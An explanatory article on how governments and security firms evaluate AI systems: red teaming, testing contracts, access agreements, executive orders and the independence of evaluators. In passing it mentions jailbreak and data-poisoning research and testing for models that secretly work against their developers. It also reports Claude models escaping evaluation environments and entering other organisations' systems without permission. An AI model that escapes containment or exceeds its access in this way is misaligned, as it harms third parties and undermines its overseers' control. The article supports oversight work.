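# How governments and security firms test whether AI systems can be trusted

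## What is being tested, and who does the testing

Governments buy and build artificial intelligence (AI) for work in which mistakes can do serious harm, such as reading satellite pictures, screening cargo and picking out military targets. They also worry about AI made by others, since a general-purpose model on sale to anyone might help a criminal break into a hospital's network. Officials learn how both kinds of AI behave through evaluations, which are planned sets of tests and checks that give evidence for or against a stated claim about a system. The claim must be specific enough to test, such as "the model refuses to help with nerve agents" rather than "the model is safe." Agencies run some evaluations themselves, and for many others they turn to private security companies whose staff attack AI systems for a living.

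AI testing grew out of military testing and computer security. The US Air Force combined its aircraft and missile testing in a single centre in 1951, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that crews came to trust whatever the testers approved. Security firms built a business on breaking into clients' networks with their permission. Powerful chatbots brought the two fields together. The United Kingdom and the United States announced institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the institutes soon began working with outside specialists.

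### Trust and trustworthiness

When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper written for the Pentagon at the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, uses this example to show how people come to trust a machine. The passenger list may well have reassured travellers, but it gave regulators no information about the aircraft.

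Trust is an attitude that people hold. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on for a stated use, based on whether it performs well, is secure and safe, and behaves as intended. Operators sometimes switch off a trustworthy system because they dislike it, or rely on an untrustworthy one because its output sounds confident.

Tate makes trustworthiness testable by setting three conditions. When used correctly, the system must (1) dependably do its job well and (2) dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and (3) the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. The third condition is easy to overlook. A self-driving car fails it if the driver has to take decisive action after hours of boredom, however well the car drives the rest of the time.

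What counts as "undesirable" is left open there, and the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a way to fill it in. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it meets the needs of its intended use and keeps doing so;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
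- secure and resilient: it withstands attack and recovers from trouble;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out what it did and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats the first item as the base for the others, because security does little to make a system trustworthy if its answers are wrong. It also declines to combine the items into a score. The items can conflict (a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse), and few settings call for all of them. Testing can measure the size of a trade-off, but somebody still has to decide which items matter most for a particular use.

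Nobody can inspect an AI system's trustworthiness directly. Tate compares AI to early bridges, which were often easier to build than to measure for strength. US defence officials and their advisers therefore favour the phrase "justified confidence", meaning the degree of certainty that the evidence from design and testing supports. The word "justified" matters more than "confidence", because a good sales demonstration can produce confidence without that evidence.

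The National Academies committee contrasts this with how air crews treat hardware, which either has the test community's approval or lacks it. Confidence in an AI-enabled system builds over time, varies with the task and can fall again. It also means different things to different people. A test director wants to know whether the system meets the conditions for release, a crew wants to know what happens when it degrades, and a senior official deciding on an AI-enabled weapon wants to know its limits and how it is likely to fail. The committee blurs the term a little by also using it for how well a system can justify its own decisions, which is closer to explainability. Tate's usage is more practical for a buyer. Under that usage, authorities need enough justified confidence to approve a system for a particular context, and how much is enough depends on what could go wrong there.

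### The model and the system around it

A model is the part of the software that learned its behaviour from examples, such as a program that labels images or the large language model behind a chatbot. An AI-enabled system is the whole arrangement of software, sensors, people and procedures that includes one or more models. Vendors tend to quote results for the model, although the public is affected by the whole system.

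Tate describes AI tools for reading medical images that helped physicians find more cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics, the same kind of tool raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is the "laboratory effect": people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The experiments had included physicians, so adding a few users to a model test doesn't guarantee that the software and its users will perform as well in practice. The users have to be working under the conditions, and with the habits, of the real job.

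A mediocre model may be good enough if a person checks every output and false alarms do little harm. An agency can therefore rarely decide whether to buy a model from its score alone. Scores are more useful for general-purpose models, where officials often want to know what anyone could do with the model.

The British cross-government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model inside it. American defence writers use "test and evaluation" for both, so anyone comparing a British and an American report needs to check whether the testers examined a model or a whole system.

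### Red teaming and assurance

In red teaming, people or programs test a system by acting as an attacker or misuser would. Red teaming matters for any computer system, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains an additional purpose it serves in machine learning.

In a conventional test plan, testers try a system at chosen points and infer what happens between them. This works for aircraft because their behaviour changes smoothly across most of the range of conditions, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, as near the speed of sound. In many machine-learning models, a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and no theory predicts where these jumps lie. A conventional plan therefore tends to make such a model look more predictable than it is. The officials'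 answer is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. They use ordinary designed experiments for the average and red teaming for the worst case, choosing each red-team attempt based on the result of the last.

A red team can prove that a system has a weakness by attacking it successfully, but even a hundred failed attacks show only that these testers did not find one in the time they had.

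Assurance is the step from test results to a decision. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, defines it as providing "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". Engineers often write this down as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Tate adds that one argument will not serve every audience, because the vendor cares about liability, the buyer about value and safety, and the regulator about the law. Which test evidence is worth collecting therefore depends on whose decision it has to support.

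### First, second and third parties

Product certification sorts testers by their relation to the product. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own product, and in second-party testing, the customer tests it. In third-party testing, the evaluator neither built the product nor is buying it.

Each arrangement has a weakness. Developers know their systems best and can look inside them, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Customers know what the system must do, but often not how it works. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they see only what others agree to show them and usually depend on one of the other parties for pay.

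The labels describe the tester's relationship to the system, not the type of organisation. A government institute is a third party when it examines a commercial chatbot that it has no plans to buy. A ministry is a second party when it tests a new translation service that another organisation built for it, and a first party if it built the service.

### The government bodies

Several of the organisations that recur in this field have changed names, and documents carry whichever name applied when somebody wrote them.

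| Name in December 2026 | Earlier names | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Safety Institute, to June 2025; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to autumn 2026 | US government's AI testing centre, at NIST |
| AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | AI Safety Institute, to February 2025 | UK government's AI testing institute |
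| Super Intelligence Office | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to November 2026 | Pentagon's AI office |
| Irregular | Pattern Labs, to 2025 | Private AI security company |

CAISSI is the main American contact point for companies that want their models tested. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its remit gives it no power to license a model or demand one for testing.

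A separate and much larger body, the NIST AI Consortium, brings companies and universities together to discuss how to measure AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium had about 280 members and that NIST had published no records of its meetings or accomplishments. Membership does not mean that NIST has tested or approved a member's product.

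UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it tests leading companies' models by agreement, often before release. It also offers Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, for free.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, has knowledge of real attackers that civilian bodies lack. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023. In October 2024 President Biden directed the centre to develop classified testing of how far AI models could assist cyberattacks, which complements NIST's unclassified work.

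The Pentagon created its AI office in late 2021 by merging several data and AI units. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported that the office was moved under the department's research chief in 2025, after many senior leaders and technical staff had left. The office writes testing frameworks that the rest of the department uses, but it is one of many military testers. A different Pentagon office produced the 2025 guidebook, and the armed services have their own test organisations and sequence of stages. The office's latest name, the Super Intelligence Office, took effect on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programmes and contract competitions continue, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also reported.

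The new American names come from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. A federal report on "SI agents" therefore concerns the same AI agents as last year's, though a newcomer could easily misread it, because superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. The order does not change earlier contracts and regulations, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on official pages in December. The legal meaning may change, since Trump also asked officials to propose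 a new statutory definition.

### The firms, and why agencies need them

Irregular tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, often in simulated computer networks. Gray Swan, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, specialises in getting models to break their own rules and runs public contests that pay outsiders to do the same. Scale AI began by labelling training data for other companies and later moved into evaluating models. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office picked it to work out how the military should test large language models.

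Non-profit research centres fall between these firms and the civil service. MITRE runs federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work for the government over the long term. It also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate wrote, also runs such centres.

Agencies hire outsiders partly because they have too few qualified people. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, describes the agency's teams as small and lists six of them, covering agent security, cyberattack, chemistry and biology, among other subjects. None of the six is hiring. A budget limit could also explain this, so it doesn't prove a shortage, but extra work has to go elsewhere. The military has had a different problem. An Air Force speaker told the National Academies committee, "We are not classically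 trained to do this [type of] T&E" (test and evaluation), and the committee concluded that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

Attacking AI systems is also a specialised skill. Testers who break chatbots every week for many clients learn tricks that an agency with only a few systems has little chance to learn, and they know which of last year's tricks still work. Firms also spread the cost of tools across their clients. Automated red teaming needs software that generates attacks, checks the results and tries again, as well as a simulated setting where a successful attack does no damage.

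Outside firms cannot supply everything an agency needs. The National Academies committee judged that the Air Force could not use commercial AI tooling unmodified, in part because many products are designed for a fast, constant network connection that a forward base may not have. A firm can be expert in jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and not know what a normal day looks like for a radar operator. The agency has to contribute that knowledge, and it needs enough competence to judge the work it is paying for.

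Demand for testing comes from AI companies as well as governments. AI company leaders have signed voluntary commitments at the White House that include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Developers were already customers of the specialist testers, so a firm that tests a model for a government may also have that model's maker as a client.

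## Choosing a tester and setting the terms

A firm can work both for a government and for the company whose model it is testing, so an agency has to consider more than a tester's skill. It also has to settle who pays, who chooses the tests, who controls the results and how much of the system the tester can see. Governments rely on five kinds of arrangement, and an agency can use several at once.

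| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who controls the results | What the tester can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contract | The agency | The agency, often with the firm's advice | Usually the agency | Whatever the agency can supply or anyone can buy |
| Research agreement | Each partner covers its own work | The partners together | The partners, as they agree | Depends on the project |
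| Voluntary access agreement | The government's testing centre | The centre, within the time the developer allows | The centre, subject to the developer's confidentiality terms | Often unreleased models with weaker safeguards |
| Evaluator inside the developer | The developer, or private donors | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator writes the report, and the developer may redact it | Sometimes nearly as much as an employee |
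| Government-funded research centre | The sponsoring agency | The sponsoring agency | Usually the sponsoring agency | Whatever the sponsor can supply, including secret material |

### Paid contracts

In September 2024 UK AISI hired Pattern Labs, the firm now called Irregular, for almost £460,000. According to PublicTechnology, the contract ran for six months, with an option for three more, and the firm had to provide a research team that met one of the institute's researchers every week. The team spent the first month agreeing the requirements with the institute and planning how to look for new attacks. It then had to keep delivering attack code, defences against those attacks, experiments that measured both, and sets of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse.

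The institute wanted attacks that get a model to help with serious crimes, such as making chemical weapons, and left out more common ones that interrupt a service or steal users' data. The models included the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. Two of the attack types on the list, poisoning a model's training data and adversarial fine-tuning (extra training that weakens a model's refusals), require the ability to train the model. Llama 2 was useful for these because Meta had published it for anyone to download and retrain.

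UK AISI was buying ongoing research here that would not end in a pass or fail result. The weekly meetings let it steer the work as results came in, which suits a field where an attack that worked last month may already have stopped working.

In July 2025 the British government signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, to help UK AISI evaluate how well models can carry out cyberattacks and act on their own. The price was twice the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The award notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), came from DSIT, the science and technology department that houses the institute.

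The department gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value (wider public benefits, such as jobs or training) 10%. Under those weights, a bidder who scores 10 points higher than a rival on quality gains 7 marks, and the rival would need a 35-point lead on price to catch up. Favouring quality makes sense for testing, since a cheap test that misses a dangerous flaw is worth very little, but it also gives the officials who mark quality a lot of responsibility. The department ran the competition through a standing government list of AI suppliers, which saves time but requires specialists to join the list before they can bid.

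### Research agreements and voluntary access

An agency can also get help without paying for it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for analysing data without copying it. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay its partner.

The partners are working on a confidentiality problem that slows down many evaluations. Developers do not want to hand over their models, owners of sensitive data cannot release it, and testers do not want to reveal their questions, because a developer could train a model on the answers. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal of running rigorous tests while keeping all three confidential. UK AISI has tried something similar with OpenMined and Anthropic,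 the company behind the Claude models, using secure enclaves. These are sealed parts of a computer that protect what runs inside them from everyone outside, including the machine's operator. An agreement of this kind produces methods for later evaluations, so it does not suit an agency that needs an answer about a particular product within a few months.

Early access to a general-purpose model is the most valuable thing an outside tester can get, and only the developer can grant it. In May 2026 CAISI announced access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with other developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers want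 these as well as the normal version, because when a model refuses a request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work on classified systems.

The weakness of voluntary access is that the developer controls the schedule. In April 2026 OpenAI changed the safeguards on its GPT-5.5 model to fix a problem before launch. UK AISI had tested an earlier version but was then unable to test the final one properly. OpenAI reported that its own outside red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. That may well be right, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word for it.

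### Evaluators inside the developer

Leading developers have begun bringing in outsiders for longer stays. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator". Accenture's staff have access similar to an employee's and can watch training, talk to Anthropic employees and examine how the company builds and releases models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules on access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that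 would bring their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with four smaller organisations on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers. It is placing six people inside the company for four months and will receive unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that the company's monitors flagged. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of a September pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements instead give each evaluator what its assessment needs. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes evaluators unlikely to come across problems that nobody thought to include.

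Government-funded research centres can handle secret material and do not depend on developers' fees. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* lists the benefits that Congress and the agencies expect from the centres' long-term ties to a sponsor, including deep knowledge of its needs and the freedom to give objective advice. However, the centres have less exposure to the newest commercial models than a firm that works inside OpenAI every week.

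### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump tried to create a common framework for American testing of the most capable models by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. By then it was clear that models such as a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a three-step process.

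1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, build a classified benchmark. This is a fixed set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattack.
2. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. Developers that take part can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Together with the government they choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

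The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quoted David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcoming the cut because companies could now fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. He understood the order to mean calendar days.

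Thirty days is a short time for testers. Pattern Labs' British contract set aside the whole first month for planning. To use the American window, an agency needs its contractors, security clearances and test software in place before the model arrives, which favours firms and research centres that already have long-running contracts.

Nobody outside the process can check how it works in practice. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Whether developers can share models abroad matters a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on American companies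 for access. Conner also describes the result as a licensing system in practice, since the government had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

Critics of the order focused on the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The order is slightly unclear on this. Three agencies build the benchmark together, and "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so a literal reader might conclude that the director sets the threshold but that the order doesn't say who applies it. On either reading, one official has the final say over a threshold that outsiders cannot see. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability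 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect, but objected that the order gives Congress's auditors no role in checking how consistently the NSA applies its threshold.

The think tank proposed that the Pentagon appoint government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do under the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. It also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none and companies cannot tell whether they qualify.

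The research centres would solve part of the problem. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so they have no stake in whether a developer's model passes, and they already hold the clearances and secure buildings. The proposal lists their existing relationships with the security agencies as another advantage, but those relationships may also make a centre hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds the centres on the list and is their main customer. The proposal would make errors easier to find, but it would be stronger if the assessors also reported to someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee with the necessary clearances.

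### CAISSI's budget and its place in government

CAISSI looks like the natural counterweight to the NSA because it is civilian, has no products to sell and already has agreements with developers. It is also very small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. UK AISI's one contract with Rethink Priorities was worth about two-thirds of that $10 million at the exchange rate of the time, although the payment may be spread over more than one year.

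The centre's leadership has been unstable. A former Anthropic researcher had been director for only days in April 2026 when the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since then. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also described a dispute in June over the centre's responsibilities. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The White House had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements.

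In October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. In the report, which CNA carried, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials, who asked not to be named, told AP that the new reporting line was informal.

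Some people see an opportunity in this, because an office close to the president may win more attention and money. Critics told AP that officials might soften or hold back findings to please an industry the White House is keen to promote. Both could be true. UK AISI faces some of the same tension, since its parent department is also responsible for growing the British AI industry. An agency that relies on a government institute's results should ask who can change a finding before it is released, just as it would ask a private firm.

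### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine summarised its four layers of control for companies that train the most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
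- an internal team that checks that those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

An external auditor who confirms that a company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour has checked only the monitoring. Finding out whether a model would help someone attack a hospital takes a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do at its best. A company could have excellent controls around a dangerous model, or hardly any around a harmless one. Government buyers who read that a model has "passed an independent audit" should find out whether the auditor examined the company's controls or the model's capabilities.

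The accord has no legal force, so for now a company that ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other, but Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and means of enforcement were unclear that day. The administration has still not explained how it will check whether companies comply. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

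It was still a change of direction, because administration officials had distrusted the organisations best qualified to do the audits. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* traced this distrust to the organisations' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Many of its supporters fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

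### How independent can a tester be?

Developers, governments and evaluators mean different things when they call a tester "independent". They may mean that it takes no money from the developer, that it can publish what it likes, or that it has no strong views about AI. Few testers meet all three conditions.

Irregular is a useful case because it is open about its business. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a partnership with the British government on vetting models' cyber abilities, and $80 million from investors to build defensive systems. These overlapping roles are part of what makes the firm useful, and UK AISI itself asked it for defences as well as attacks.

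A company that sells defences benefits when governments believe that AI is dangerous, and a company that depends on developers benefits when its clients' models look safe. These incentives do not cancel out, because a firm could exaggerate the threat from AI in general and still go easy on a particular client. They are not evidence that Irregular has skewed a result, but they give an agency reason to want a firm's client list even if it does not suspect the firm.

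Refusing developers' money does not make testers fully independent, because they still need access to the developers' models. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A tester who annoys a developer may be denied access to its next model. This risk applies to charities as much as to companies, and to government institutes that rely on voluntary agreements.

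The 2008 financial crisis is the standard warning about shopping for a lenient auditor. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade packages of loans. According to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when an agency's analyst had doubts, the bank took its business to a more lenient agency. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this, because a strict agency lost fees immediately, while penalties for bad ratings came years later. AI developers can shop around in the same way, especially while there are no common rules about what an audit has to include.

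Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that would fund evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to run something like this pool, accrediting evaluators as well as funding them. With a pool, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on giving developers favourable verdicts. This would work much less well if developers could still choose from the list of accredited evaluators, because evaluators would compete to be picked, so whoever runs the pool needs to assign the testers as well as pay them.

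Sacks has objected more broadly, dismissing outside assessments as "pseudoscience" and criticising METR, a non-profit that measures how much work AI agents can do unaided, for its links to people and investors around Anthropic. These complaints about method and motive need separate answers.

Evaluators acknowledge many weaknesses in their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, described the testing of systems with several AI agents as "a mess". These weaknesses limit what a test can predict, but they don't make the work pseudoscience. If a tester reports that an agent broke into a practice network in 12 of 20 attempts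 (an invented figure), another team with the same software can repeat the exercise and check the result. It would be fair to call the work pseudoscience if an evaluator announced that a model was safe and kept the method secret. The best reply to Sacks is therefore Siegel-Singh's advice that evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. Confidentiality clauses are the most common obstacle to doing so.

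The complaint about motive has some basis too. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its donors have ties to effective altruism. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* also reports METR's position that it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and that it relies on donations, which came to $71 million in six months. METR does accept free use of the companies' models for testing.

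METR's record with Anthropic is a partial check on its impartiality. In November 2026 it concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward for a firm whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder said that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. He also admitted that the company "redacted a lot", which made the work harder for others to check. But a group worried about AI would also expect to find that development is speeding up, so the report is stronger evidence against the charge of loyalty to Anthropic than against the charge of alarmism.

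Every tester has interests and opinions, but an agency can use more than one kind of tester. A commercial firm with developer clients and a non-profit that worries about human extinction are likely to err in different directions, so the agency can be more confident in findings they share. More than 200 researchers and evaluators called for something similar in a September 2026 letter, which urged developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave editorial control with the evaluators.

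### Accreditation

In more established industries, buyers can rely on accreditation, the formal recognition that a testing body is competent and impartial, but little of it exists for AI. Britain has studied the options in the most detail, in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The department counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country and found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues them.

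The department compared three routes: certifying or registering individual professionals, as happens with teachers and dentists; certifying a process, such as a particular way of testing for bias; and accrediting whole firms. It judged that the market was not mature enough for process certification or accreditation to achieve much yet. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate could suggest agreement that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Certification is also slow. In an older scheme for computer security products, it takes six months to a year on average, and many firms drop out because of the cost.

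The department therefore started with people. It set up a consortium that, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, will write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that testers need. This will do little to help an agency that has to choose a red team this year, because the consortium's products are a foundation for a later scheme and AI attacks change faster than professional syllabuses.

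Buyers will soon see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS is developing accreditation for the bodies that issue them. UKAS checks the certifying body, which in turn checks that a company has orderly procedures for its AI work. The certificate can show an agency that a supplier is well run, but not whether the supplier's staff can break a chatbot.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced developers. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong rules prevent testing for show, while Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when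 they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. The two positions are compatible if the law sets out what an adequate audit contains, which was one of the questions Newsom gave to his experts.

Until such schemes mature, an agency has to examine bidders itself. A cheap way is to plant flaws in a small system, give the same system to each finalist, and compare what they find and how clearly they explain it.

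### What the contract should contain

Many problems between an agency, a tester and a developer arise because they didn't put the terms in writing beforehand. The cases above suggest nine terms to include.

1. The version under test. The contract should identify the model, its settings and its safeguards, and reserve time for a retest if the developer changes any of them before launch. UK AISI lacked that opportunity with GPT-5.5.

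2. Access, item by item. DSIT's list is a reasonable start: the limits of the system's intended use, its training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the documents on who manages it. If the owner refuses an item, the tester should be free to report the refusal.

3. Control of the test plan. The agency approves the plan after a short scoping period, as UK AISI did with Pattern Labs. The developer can correct mistakes of fact about its system but cannot strike out a test.

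4. Conflicts of interest. The tester discloses its clients, investors and products, and those of its subcontractors, and updates the list during the work. If it sells defences, a different firm should supply the fix for any flaw it finds, or at least check that the fix works.

5. Payment. The fee should not depend on the result or on the launch date, and the developer should have no say in whether the agency renews the contract.

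6. Ownership. The agency needs the right to reuse the attack code and test questions on later systems. The firm will want to keep its general techniques for other clients, which is fair, as long as it keeps the questions and the agency's data to itself.

7. Records. The tester hands over its software, its logs and a count of all attempts, including the failed ones, in a form that another team could use to repeat the work. Without these records the agency has to take the tester's conclusions on trust, and it will struggle to change supplier.

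8. Redaction and publication. Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are a good model. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learned in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

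9. Accidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of evaluation environments, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The contract should settle in advance who can stop a test, who has to warn the victims and how quickly, and who pays for the damage.

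## Turning "trustworthy" into a test plan

Once a contract settles who will test a system and on what terms, the testers need a plan. The word "trustworthy" gives them little to work with, because no single result could show that a system lacks this quality. The Department of Defense has the same problem with its own principles, which require its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, among other things. Its testing officials conceded in their 2025 guidebook that nobody has settled how to measure such qualities. They want testers to help officials write the requirements, so that a test could show whether a system meets each one.

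One of the department's rules requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force. That word is too vague to test. A version that a system could fail might require trained operators at the end of a ten-hour shift to cancel a mistaken attack within five seconds in at least 95% of trials. These numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be a hard decision for somebody senior.

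Official guidance recommends starting with the purpose of the test. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and then check that their tests measure it. For example, an exam on customs law could measure legal knowledge very well and still reveal little about whether a system can spot a false invoice. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) likewise builds a set of tests from an organisation's own objectives.

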